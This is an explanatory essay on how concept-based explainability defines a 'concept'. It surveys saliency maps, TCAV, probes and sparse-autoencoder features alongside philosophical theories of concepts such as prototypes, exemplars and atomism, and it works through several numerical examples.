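# What counts as a concept in concept-based explainability

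## What concept-based explanations are and what they refer to

A concept-based explanation explains what a neural network does in terms of concepts such as "striped" or "polite". Most other explanations use the raw input, such as the pixels of a picture or the tokens of a text (words and pieces of words). Both kinds belong to explainable AI, the field that studies why trained models produce the outputs they do. Such explanations are needed because nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand. Developers choose a training procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and those numbers come without labels. Researchers largely agree on why they want explanations in terms of concepts, but not on what a concept is. The definition matters because it determines what an explanation is about and what would make it wrong.

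### Why pixels and tokens left people unsatisfied

Early methods for explaining why a network labelled a photograph "zebra" gave every pixel a weight. A saliency map colours each pixel by how much the zebra score would change if that pixel changed slightly (the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel). Related methods give a weight to each token of a text. Such feature attributions are still among the most common explanations, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026).

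If the map highlights the animal's flank, the network could equally be responding to stripes, strong contrast or a horse-shaped body. In their survey of the field, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) treat this ambiguity as the fundamental complaint about attribution methods. These methods also have technical faults, such as some producing much the same map after the network's parameters have been scrambled. Better methods might fix those faults, but even a perfect map would show only where the decisive pixels are, and the reader would still have to guess which of their properties matter.

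In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, so that a network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to get an approximate ground truth, since a network that stayed accurate had been using the picture. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. They judged correctly 52% of the time, where chance was 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Kim and colleagues' concept scores tracked the ground truth closely, but the workers never saw those scores. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against saliency maps and only indirect evidence that concepts would have helped people more.

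Later work has mostly strengthened this criticism. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that none of the attribution methods tested helped users with one task, understanding a model's failures. When the important regions of two classes looked alike, attribution maps didn't help, however faithful they were to the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still recommend attribution for debugging and first audits, but not for finding out how the model represents its input and computes with it.

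A concept-based explanation for the zebra classifier might be that, across zebra photographs, the zebra score is generally sensitive to "striped" and much less sensitive to "dotted". Kim and colleagues found roughly this for GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier at the time. The explanation covers the whole class, whereas a saliency map covers one photograph.

The case for concepts is, if anything, easier to make with text. A reference letter can be lukewarm even though every word in it is kind, and no weighting of its tokens will show this. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, accordingly allows for concepts that a text conveys only implicitly.

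### Layers, activations, neurons and probes

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is the activation at that layer, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number. A neuron here means one of those axes. If a layer has 512 neurons, each input photograph becomes a point in 512-dimensional space, and photographs that the network treats alike tend to be near one another.

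Cutting the network at a chosen layer splits it in two:

f(x) = g(h(x))

Here x is the input, h is the part of the network up to the cut, h(x) is the activation, and g is the rest of the network, which turns the activation into a prediction. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) uses this notation to compare methods that otherwise share little vocabulary.

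The same f can be split at any layer, and the choice affects how easily a concept can be detected. Kim and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could pick out concepts at successive layers. Colours were easy to pick out throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to pick out in the later layers. So a claim that the network represents stripes is always a claim about a particular layer.

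The simplest case would be a neuron that stands for one concept, though real neurons are often messier. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal "blue" neuron in a language model. Its value is large whenever the current token is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and turning it up or down shifts the output towards or away from blue-related things.

More commonly, researchers use a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from the whole activation. To build one for "striped":

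1. Collect a probe dataset, meaning photographs of striped things and photographs of other things, with labels.
2. Run each photograph through h and keep the activation.
3. Fit a list of weights w, one per neuron, and a constant b, so that w · h(x) + b comes out positive for striped photographs and negative for the others.
4. Check the result on photographs that played no part in the fitting.

If the probe does well in the last step, the activation contains information about stripes that a simple classifier can extract, but this doesn't show that g uses the information. For example, an activation may record that the sun was shining in a photograph even if the prediction would be the same on a cloudy day. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give this limitation as one reason not to rely on explanations fitted after training.

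### Four things that go by the name of "the concept"

In the sentence "the classifier uses the concept 'striped'", "concept" could refer to four things. The first is the property of being striped, which zebras and deckchairs have whether or not a classifier exists. The second is a set of examples that show the property, such as thirty photographs. The third is the property's trace inside the network, which may be a neuron, a direction, or some other pattern in the activations. The fourth is the word "striped". Papers often call any of the four "the concept", sometimes more than one of them within a page.

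Kim and colleagues define a concept by choosing a set of examples, then look for a vector in activation space to represent it. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, loosely define a concept as the vector itself. Kůr and colleagues use "concept" only for the property, which they write as a function from inputs to a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and treat its representation in the network separately. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but a result about concepts in one sense can be mistaken for a result about concepts in another.

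The examples chosen for a concept can easily fail to isolate the intended property. Kim and colleagues collected photographs for the concept "CEO", found the matching vector, and used it to rank pictures of stripes. Pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because CEOs often wear suits, so the vector labelled "CEO" at least partly represented clothing. They also point out that a random set of photographs will still yield a vector, even if the photographs have no relevant property in common. They therefore repeat the fitting many times and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent across runs.

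A set of examples may convey little to the people who see it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) had 59 participants rate a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. The explanations were sets of five other photographs, without text, that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI might be relying on the background. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity casts doubt on an AI's robustness. Still, average ratings did not differ significantly between sets with the same background (55.0 out of 100) and sets with varied backgrounds (53.6), and only five people clearly preferred the varied backgrounds.

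Earlier studies found that concept-based explanations help people catch this sort of bias, but Müller and Klausing note that those studies mostly used features that are easy to isolate, such as a watermark on a medical scan. By contrast, five photographs of a person by a railway line share many properties, and the viewer has to work out which one the explanation refers to.

A word helps identify a property, but it is not the property itself. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) treats communication as one of thirteen things that concepts make possible. For example, the word "zebra" can evoke the same concept in speaker and listener. The word also appears in "zebra crossing", where no animal is involved. In a network, a word can be a poor match for a trace because someone has to attach it and may choose the wrong one.

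### The definitions in print

Surveys define "concept" in several ways, and the definitions differ on cases that come up in practice.

*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) quotes Poeta and colleagues' survey as defining concepts as high-level features of the input that humans can interpret and that are important to the model's decision. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring model relies on gender, and finds that it doesn't. Under this definition, gender was never a concept for that model, so the auditor cannot report that "the concept of gender has no influence" without contradiction. It seems better to identify a concept first and then test whether it is important to the model. The glossary of the published survey leaves importance to the decision out of its definition, perhaps unintentionally. It requires only a high-level abstraction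 that people can understand and that captures key features or patterns in the data.

The published survey also sorts concepts into four types, using bird recognition as its example. A symbolic concept is an attribute that people define, such as "beak". An unsupervised concept basis is a cluster of samples that the network groups together, such as green birds. A prototype is a training example or part of one, such as a particular hooked beak, and a textual concept is a piece of a written description, such as "a bird with bright feathers". In terms of the distinction above, these are respectively a property, a trace, an example and a phrase. The typology is a useful map of the literature, but it puts different kinds of things under one heading.

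Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, decline to define the term, remarking that a precise definition is "not easy". They list three properties that a concept-based explanation should have instead:

- **Meaningfulness.** An example of the concept means something on its own, and different people associate similar meanings with it. A single pixel fails; a patch of striped hide passes.
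- **Coherency.** Examples of the concept look alike and differ from examples of other concepts.
- **Importance.** The concept's presence is necessary for correctly predicting the class.

This approach has the advantage that researchers can test for the properties. Ghorbani and colleagues built a method that cuts photographs into segments and groups those with similar activations, then showed the groups to about 30 people. Participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that humans had labelled by hand. This is good evidence that the groups are coherent. Participants agreed less about what the groups meant. When they described a group in one word, on average 56% chose the most frequent word or a synonym of it. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head", which are different concepts.

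Coherency, as stated, suits stripes better than it suits "polite" or "dangerous", whose instances need not resemble one another. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate importance by saying that the object is necessary for the prediction and the background colour is not, but a network may depend on whatever its training pictures had in common. Their own method found that the most important concept for predicting "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey. An explanation of the network has to describe what its prediction depends on, even if that is not necessary to being a basketball.

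Lee and colleagues use a third notion by default, which they call the most common in the field. On this view, a concept is anything that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". They contrast it with the view from knowledge representation, the branch of AI that encodes knowledge in logic, where a concept is a logical predicate, something true or false of an object, characterised by its relations to other predicates. For example, a head is part of a person, so a network that detects a head should, other things being equal, also register a person. This definition is stricter than the natural-language one, since a network could respond quite reliably to heads and to persons without its responses reflecting the link between them. Lee and colleagues consider such structure underexplored in work on explanation.

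Two cases show how these accounts can disagree about what counts as a concept without anyone being wrong about the network. In the first, a classifier's activations distinguish striped from plain, but its predictions don't depend on the distinction. "Striped" is a concept by Lee and colleagues' default, but not by the definition they quote from the survey, and it fails Ghorbani and colleagues' test of importance. In the second, the network treats a cluster of image patches alike, but nobody can describe the cluster in words. The survey's typology includes such clusters, while Lee and colleagues' default excludes them.

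The problem extends beyond explainable AI. Shani compared ten mathematical frameworks for concepts, from geometry to game theory, and found none that naturally supports everything psychologists and AI researchers want concepts to do.

### The main positions

Researchers have built methods on at least six definitions of a concept. Some define a concept by a set of examples, so the photographs they choose determine what "striped" means. Others use human-defined concepts, which are attributes that people can name and annotate before anyone looks inside the model. Many identify a concept with a direction, a vector in activation space along which inputs become more striped. Those who find a single direction too restrictive use a subspace or a region, such as the part of activation space that striped inputs occupy. Causal methods treat a concept as a variable that researchers can change by intervention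 to see whether the prediction changes. The broadest definition, which Barez and colleagues adopt, includes any distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Researchers often search for these model-native concepts with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

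## What philosophers and psychologists mean by a concept

Several of the definitions of a concept that AI researchers use have counterparts in an older debate among philosophers and psychologists, who still disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main options. A concept may be a mental representation, one of the components that make up thoughts. It may be an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about them. Or it may be an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word, which could exist even if nobody ever thought of it. Cognitive scientists mostly assume that concepts are representations. Researchers can judge whether a network has a concept by watching its behaviour if concepts are abilities, but they have to look inside the network if concepts are representations.

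A concept has an extension, the set of things it applies to, and an intension, the condition that makes it apply to them. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) specifies "metro" by its extension, pointing to every metro system on earth, and "tree" by its intension, listing what a thing needs to be a tree, such as a stem and roots. Two concepts can share an extension and still differ. If every animal with a heart also has kidneys, then "has a heart" and "has kidneys" apply to the same animals but are different concepts.

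### Definitions

On the classical theory, a concept is a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes this definition as a set of conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for being an instance of the concept. The standard example is "bachelor", with the conditions "unmarried" and "man". As Margolis and Laurence describe the theory, a person decides whether something is a bird by breaking the concept into its components and checking whether each one applies. If any does not, the thing is not a bird. Learning the concept is the reverse process of assembling those components. The theory's main attraction is that the same few components explain how people learn a concept, how they sort things under it and what the word refers to.

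The main difficulty with the classical theory is that hardly anyone has found the definitions it requires. Philosophers have been trying to repair the definition of knowledge as justified true belief since Edmund Gettier challenged it in 1963, and they still don't agree on a replacement. Ordinary categories are also hard to define. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in two separate sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends, both with one another and often with their own earlier answers. This doesn't refute the classical theory outright, because a definition could contain vague terms. But people also judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify them faster, and a definition that both satisfy doesn't explain these differences.

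A network with a classical concept of "bachelor" would need one component for "unmarried", another for "man", and a later step that responds only when both are present. Changing either should flip the answer, but making the man older or changing his clothes should not affect it.

### Prototypes and exemplars

The best-known alternative came out of experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, took up Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that the things a word covers may have overlapping features, as members of a family do, without all sharing any one feature. They chose six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, with twenty members each, and had four hundred students list attributes of these items. Four of the categories had only one attribute that was true of all twenty members, and the other two had none. For fruit it was "you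 eat it", which is also true of other foods. The items that people had earlier rated as the best examples of a category strongly tended to have attributes that many other members shared.

In prototype theory, a concept is a summary of typical features, and a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of them. Rosch was more cautious, stressing that her principles concerned how categories form in a culture, not how a mind processes them.

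Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, did without the summary. On their account people judge a new item entirely by its similarity to remembered cases, or exemplars. An example with small numbers shows how the two theories can come apart. Suppose someone remembers four birds and four fish, and describes each by five features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| | Flies | Sings | Swims | Has gills | Has legs |
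|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, wren, sparrow (each) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Remembered penguin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the four birds | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Trout, salmon, cod, herring (each) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New penguin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A simple prototype classifier compares the new penguin with each average and adds up the differences. The distance to the average bird is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.25. The distance to the average fish is 2, with 1 for the gills and 1 for the legs, so the classifier labels the penguin a fish.

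An exemplar classifier compares it with every remembered animal instead. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* gives the usual formula for turning a distance d into a similarity s:

s = e^(−d)

The remembered penguin is at distance 0 and contributes 1. The three songbirds are at distance 3 and contribute about 0.05 each, for a bird total of 1.15. Each fish is at distance 2 and contributes about 0.135, for a fish total of 0.54. The bird total is higher, so the penguin is classified as a bird. Lieto (2019) likewise points out in *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended* that a penguin is quite unlike a typical bird, but easy to classify for anyone who already knows a penguin.

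This doesn't settle the matter in favour of exemplars, because a prototype theorist can give some features more weight. If gills count triple, the penguin's distance to the fish prototype rises to 4 and it is classified as a bird again. Rosch's typicality findings are also weaker evidence for prototypes than they may seem, because an exemplar classifier also treats robins as more typical birds. A new robin would score 3.05 for similarity to the remembered birds, compared with 1.15 for the penguin.

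A more telling test relies on how similarity falls off with distance. One identical memory and one at distance 4 give a total similarity of 1.02, while two memories at distance 2 give only 0.27, although the average distance is the same. Exemplar theory therefore predicts that one close match helps more than two moderate ones. The results of four experiments by Medin and Schaffer fitted this account better than rival accounts in which each feature counts separately.

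Prototype and exemplar theories both have trouble explaining more than quick sorting. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, which is typical neither of pets nor of fish, so the prototype of a pet fish doesn't come from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish". Exemplar theory leaves the initial classification unexplained, because somebody must already have classed a penguin as a bird to store it as an example of one. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2022) cites the psychologist Gregory Murphy for the stronger claim that there are no exemplar theories of concepts. Presumably a theory of how people classify things can be right without being a theory of concepts.

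To find a prototype in a network, one would look for a typical point among the activations for birds and check that the network's response weakens as inputs move away from it. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors develops this geometry further in his work on conceptual spaces. A response that depends on particular training pictures would be evidence for exemplars. Retraining without the few penguins in a large collection would barely move the average bird, but it would remove an exemplar classifier's best evidence about penguins. In the small example, removing the one penguin cuts the bird total from 1.15 to 0.15.

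### Theories, atoms and several things at once

If surgeons alter a dog to look exactly like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog. Resemblance can't explain that answer. According to the theory-theory, concepts are like the terms of a scientific theory, and people classify things partly by reasoning from what they believe. Even a child has a basic theory of biology in which being a dog depends more on hidden properties than on looks. The problem is that a concept's content then depends on the beliefs around it. Two people with different beliefs about dogs would have different concepts of a dog, which makes it hard to say what they disagree about.

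A network with this sort of concept should still answer "dog" when given a description of the surgery, and should also predict that the animal's puppies will look like dogs. Raez's *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022) finds evidence that networks can represent non-trivial inferential relations between concepts, but considers our ability to identify the concepts severely limited. A theory-theorist would find these conclusions hard to reconcile, because on that theory one can't identify a concept without knowing its relations to others.

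The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, defended conceptual atomism, the view that the concepts expressed by single words have no internal structure and get their content from their relation to the world. The view builds on an argument by Saul Kripke about names. The only thing many people know about Kurt Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. If it turned out that he had stolen the proof from a man called Schmitt, they would have been wrong about Gödel, but they would still have been talking about him and not about Schmitt. Similarly, someone could be wrong about nearly everything to do with birds and still be thinking about birds.

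A concept with no internal structure doesn't explain why robins seem better examples of birds than penguins. An atomist can reply that typicality is part of what people believe about birds and doesn't affect what "bird" refers to. Applied to a network, atomism would mean that a component represents birds if it has the right causal relation to them, whatever else is connected to it. The atomist must then specify which causal relation is right, because birds also affect the parts of an image classifier that respond to edges and to blue sky, and those parts don't represent birds.

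In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Edouard Machery thinks psychologists should drop the word "concept". He sees little sign that philosophers and psychologists are converging after twenty years of controversy. If concepts are the bodies of knowledge that people call up by default when they classify or reason, then prototypes, exemplars and theories all qualify, and people have all of them. Machery thinks these have too little in common to count as one kind of thing. Less radical pluralists keep the word, and say either that one concept has several structures or that people have several concepts of the same thing, such as a cat.

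The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Machery's *Doing Without Concepts* accepts much of the book's detail but finds that it falls far short of supporting a step as drastic as dropping the notion of a concept from psychology. *The Theoretical Indispensability of Concepts* (2020) adds that Machery's own claims about mental processing are hard to understand without concepts as the constituents of thoughts, the older notion he rejects.

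It is at least possible to build a system that represents a concept in several ways, as pluralism proposes. Lieto describes DUAL-PECCS, a classification system that stores a prototype of a dog, individual dogs such as Lassie, and strict facts, such as that dogs are animals. A proposed extension first looks for a close enough exemplar, then considers prototypes, and lets theory-like knowledge override the prototype. If a trained network also had several representations of "bird", a method that found one of them might have found only the one used for quick recognition.

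### What concepts are supposed to do

Philosophers and psychologists agree more about what concepts are for. People use concepts to sort things, for example into birds and everything else. Concepts also support inference, so a person who learns that an animal is a bird expects it to lay eggs. People can combine concepts, which lets them understand "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday" without having any idea of a typical one. They can also apply concepts correctly or incorrectly. Someone who mistakes a bat for a bird at dusk has misapplied the concept of a bird, not applied a different concept that covers both.

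A typical explanation method tests sorting and, to a small extent, inference. A probe for "striped" tests only sorting. Kim and colleagues' concept scores also measure how a class score changes when the activation moves along the concept's vector, which tests one of the many inferences the concept supports, from "striped" to "zebra". Neither method tests whether the network can combine "striped" with "deckchair".

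Correctness is even harder to establish, because the researcher's labels set the standard. Suppose a probe for "striped" responds to a picket fence. The network may have misclassified the fence as striped, or it may have correctly detected parallel lines, a property nobody labelled. The probe makes the same error in both cases. The "CEO" vector that partly represented clothing had the same problem, because labelled pictures fix only part of a concept's extension, and many intensions fit that part.

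### Freiesleben's two conditions

Since nobody agrees on what a concept is, Freiesleben asks only when a part of a model represents one. A part U represents a learned concept C if it meets two conditions:

- **Coactivation.** U becomes active when the model receives instances of C.
- **Functional role.** Removing or manipulating U takes away or changes the role that C plays in the prediction.

The part of a network that represents a concept can be a single variable or a combination of many. A part represents addition, for example, if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it. A concept counts as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Freiesleben deliberately leaves out the ability to combine concepts, and treats only sorting and performing tasks as essential.

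A major strength of the proposal is that researchers can find it false of a given network. A probe tests only for coactivation, so researchers also have to intervene on the network, and Freiesleben argues that much of the evidence for concepts in single neurons doesn't include this step. However, the conditions don't fully determine which concept a part represents. If every bird in the test pictures has feathers and nothing else does, the same part can meet the conditions for both "bird" and "feathered". Researchers would need a picture of something like a plucked chicken or a feather boa to tell the two apart. The second condition can also fail simply because the network has a spare copy of the part and still works without the original.

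*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, such as stripes. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the mechanisms by which trained networks work.) The paper defines a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Freiesleben's conditions are close to this definition, since coactivation corresponds to carrying information and functional role corresponds to driving behaviour.

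The word "function" implies that a component can be wrong. A component whose function is to register birds makes an error when it responds to a bat, whereas for a component that merely tends to be active for birds, the same response only slightly lowers the rate of coactivation. Williams and colleagues leave open what determines a vector's content, for instance what makes it represent cats and not cat-shaped things. The candidates include its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles. An atomist would presumably look to the inputs, and a theory-theorist to the other vehicles.

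The question has already changed experiments. Some researchers trained probes to predict whether a sentence was true from a language model's activations, and one team described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised poorly, and that information counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Williams and colleagues recount that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the activations to see whether the outputs changed accordingly.

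### Does a network have concepts or stand-ins for them?

Freiesleben uses "represent" as scientists do when they say that the variable m represents mass in Newton's laws. The comparison is questionable, because physicists gave m its meaning and nobody assigns meanings to a network's weights. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes a relational sense, in which one thing stands for another, from a functional sense suited to patterns of activity in brains and networks. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, sets the relational sense aside and asks whether networks themselves have concepts, as people and some animals do.

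The standard is meant to be modest. A concept should be fairly stable, open to revision, and connected to other meaningful representations. The parrot Alex could say in what respect two unfamiliar objects were the same or different, such as colour or shape, which is a good reason to credit him with concepts of colour and shape. Boge argues that networks have only functional concept proxies. Such a proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in some set T, but fails to do so in at least one task outside T.

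In one of Boge's examples, from particle physics, a network had learned to tell simulated collisions that produced a new particle from those that didn't. When physicists removed the information about the particle's mass from the data, the network performed worse, and in the simpler of two simulations it did no better than chance. Something in the network evidently functioned like the concept "mass". But the network had no conception of particles that scatter and decay, so Boge denies that it had the concept.

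A second example is an image generator from 2018. Switching off the units associated with trees removed trees from its pictures, which looks like good evidence that it had a concept of a tree. Other units produced greyish-violet smudges in its pictures of bedrooms. Boge concludes that the network has learned correlations between pixels and has no concept of a bed, because smudges are as much a part of its bedrooms as beds are. This is less convincing than the physics example, because some parts of a system can be meaningless when the rest are not, just as a person who sees spots during a migraine still has the concept of a bed.

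The argument from missing connections is the strong one, but it works best against a network trained for a single narrow task. A language model that uses "mass" correctly in a problem about particle decay, in a question about flour, and when correcting someone's mistake displays the connections to "particle" and "decay" that the physics classifier lacked. Boge also doubts that training towards one objective can produce concepts flexible enough to take in new connections. But the single objective of predicting text rewards both arithmetic and music criticism, and a model given a description of a newly discovered flightless bird can reason about it for the rest of the conversation without any change to its parameters. Boge expected something of the kind, and allowed that systems with several types of input might soon make it much more defensible to speak of concepts.

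That leaves the definition of a proxy, which is too easy to satisfy because one failure outside T is enough. A child who calls a bat a bird fails at a task that a zoologist's concept handles, but it would be odd to say that the child has no concept of a bird. Anyone who claims that a language model has only a proxy for "bird" would have to point to failures that people with the concept don't share, and that come from a missing connection rather than a slip. Such failures may well exist for particular terms and models, but someone has to find them case by case. Boge also urges caution because concepts may require consciousness. No amount of correct usage could answer that concern, but the detailed examples don't depend on it.

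Correct usage is also evidence about a whole model, while a concept-based explanation is usually about one part of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can sensibly say a chess computer thinks it is good to get its queen out early, even when nothing in its program represents that idea. Likewise, a language model could use "bird" faultlessly even if the direction researchers had labelled "bird" tracked only whether the text mentions birds. "Proxy" is a good description of such a direction, because it stands in for the concept in the tasks the researchers tried but could fail in another task.

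## Concepts as sets of examples

When researchers label a direction in a network "bird", the label usually comes from the photographs they used to find the direction. On one view, the concept is that set of examples, or at least the examples specify it well enough that nobody has to write a definition.

This view is appealing because people can often point to instances of something they can't define. They agree that a chair is furniture without knowing any condition that all furniture meets, and a doctor may recognise a worrying scan before being able to say what is wrong with it. These people can use a method that requires only examples. Kim and colleagues stress that the examples needn't come from the network's training data or correspond to its labels. They collected 30 pictures per concept with an image search engine, and found that "arms" mattered more to a classifier's "dumbbell" class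 than the other concepts they tried.

Researchers also use examples when they start from a direction in activation space, because a direction comes without a meaning. To find out what a dictionary feature (one entry of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns) responds to, they look for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that in practice a set of examples, rather than a vector, determines the interpretation.

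### Testing with concept activation vectors

The best-known method built on examples is testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It produced the concept scores for zebras and captions described earlier. To find out whether a classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes, Kim and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Collect positive examples, such as photographs of striped things, and contrast examples, usually random photographs.
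2. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets by their activations h(x) at a chosen layer.
3. Take the vector v of length 1 that stands at right angles to the probe's flat boundary and points to the striped side. This normal vector is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph x of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra score rises as the activation moves a tiny distance along v.
5. Count the zebra photographs for which the score rises, and divide by the number of zebra photographs.

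The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

Here g is the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the zebra score. The gradient ∇g lists how much that score changes for a small increase in each neuron. Suppose the layer has only two neurons, v is (0.8, 0.6), and there are four photographs of zebras:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
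| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 |

The class score rises for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 3/4 = 0.75. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x), so the second photograph, where stripes barely help, adds as much as the first, where they help a lot. A TCAV score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect on the class.

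Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, from level 0 (none) to level 4. For level 1, the method gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level. This was consistent with the network's errors, since it often mistook level 1 for level 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight. The approach worked well here because nobody had to define an aneurysm in terms of pixels, and the result was specific enough for an expert to disagree with.

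### Learning as a match between two sets

TCAV computes a vector from the examples and then uses that vector to represent the concept. Zhang and colleagues instead define a human concept as the set of examples itself, a set C of data points. Each dictionary feature in the network also defines a set, which consists of the inputs that activate it. The network has learned a human concept to the extent that one of these sets matches C.

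In the simplest kind of sparse autoencoder, which uses an activation function called ReLU, feature i is active on an activation x when

wᵢ · x + bᵢ > 0

where wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ a constant. (Zhang and colleagues call the feature a neuron.) Each feature therefore splits the space in two with a flat boundary, much as a probe does. Several features can also act as a unit, which picks out the set θ of points where all of them are active. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three grades of success:

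- Detection requires that θ cover C, apart from points with zero probability. If C is "bird", every bird must activate the unit, but bats may activate it as well.
- Separation requires that θ and C be the same set within the data. Every bird activates all the features in the unit, and everything else in the data fails to activate at least one.
- Approximation extends the comparison to the whole activation space, including places where the data have no points. The points that the unit misses or wrongly includes must have a total weight of at most ε, or ν(C Δ θ) ≤ ε, where ν says how much each part of the space counts.

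Whether a unit can separate a concept depends on how the data lie. Write D for the data points outside C, and Conv(A) for the convex hull of a set A, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around its points. One feature can separate C exactly when

Conv(C) ∩ cl(Conv(D)) = ∅

In words, the hull around the birds must not touch the hull around everything else. The symbol cl adds a set's limit points, which makes a difference only when there are infinitely many of them. Several features together can separate C exactly when

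Conv(C) ∩ cl(D) = ∅

This is a weaker demand. The hull around the birds must contain no non-birds, but the non-birds may surround it.

Suppose a concept's points lie at 4, 5 and 6 on a line, and the other points lie at 1, 2, 8 and 9. The hull of the other points runs from 1 to 9 and contains the concept's points, so no single feature can separate the two groups. Two features together can, if one is active above 3 and the other below 7. If the point at 5 belonged to the other group, no number of features could separate them, because any feature active at both 4 and 6 is also active at 5.

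These theorems show when suitable features could exist but not whether training finds them, so Zhang and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders. They measured how well features matched a concept with the F1 score, which is 1 when the features pick out every example of the concept and nothing else. On artificial two-dimensional data, a concept surrounded by others scored 0.405 with one feature and 0.887 with seven. On photographs, the score for "tench", a fish, rose from 0.446 with one feature to 0.768 with five. On sentences from Yelp reviews, the score for one-star reviews rose much less, from 0.541 with one feature to 0.590 with three.

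With ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 concepts in the photographs and reviews scored best with several features. Top-K autoencoders keep only the k strongest features for each input. When these were included in the comparison, a single feature gave the best overall score for 12 of the 15 concepts. The number of features a concept needs therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

Zhang and colleagues examined 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They treated each letter of the alphabet as a concept whose examples were the tokens beginning with it. The region they assigned to a letter roughly coincided with that set of tokens for only 5% of the autoencoder-letter pairs. The region for "b" also included "getBean" and "listBox", as if the feature responded to a "b" somewhere near the start. Zhang and colleagues then tried to describe the "b" region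 with a verbal rule, which scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

That drop is a problem for defining a concept by a sample of examples, because a rule can agree with nearly all the examples checked and still describe the wrong set.

### Many concepts fit the same examples

Suppose the positive examples for "striped" are thirty close-ups of zebras. These photographs fit the concepts "black-and-white" and "animal hide" as well as they fit "striped". Adding more zebras won't separate the three concepts, and neither will a more flexible boundary, such as that of a concept activation region, because researchers would fit it to the same photographs.

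What often decides between the candidates is the contrast set, which gets much less attention. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, work out the effect for the simplest kind of concept vector, which runs from the average activation of the contrast examples to the average activation of the positive ones. Its expected value is

E[v] = μ(concept) − μ(contrast)

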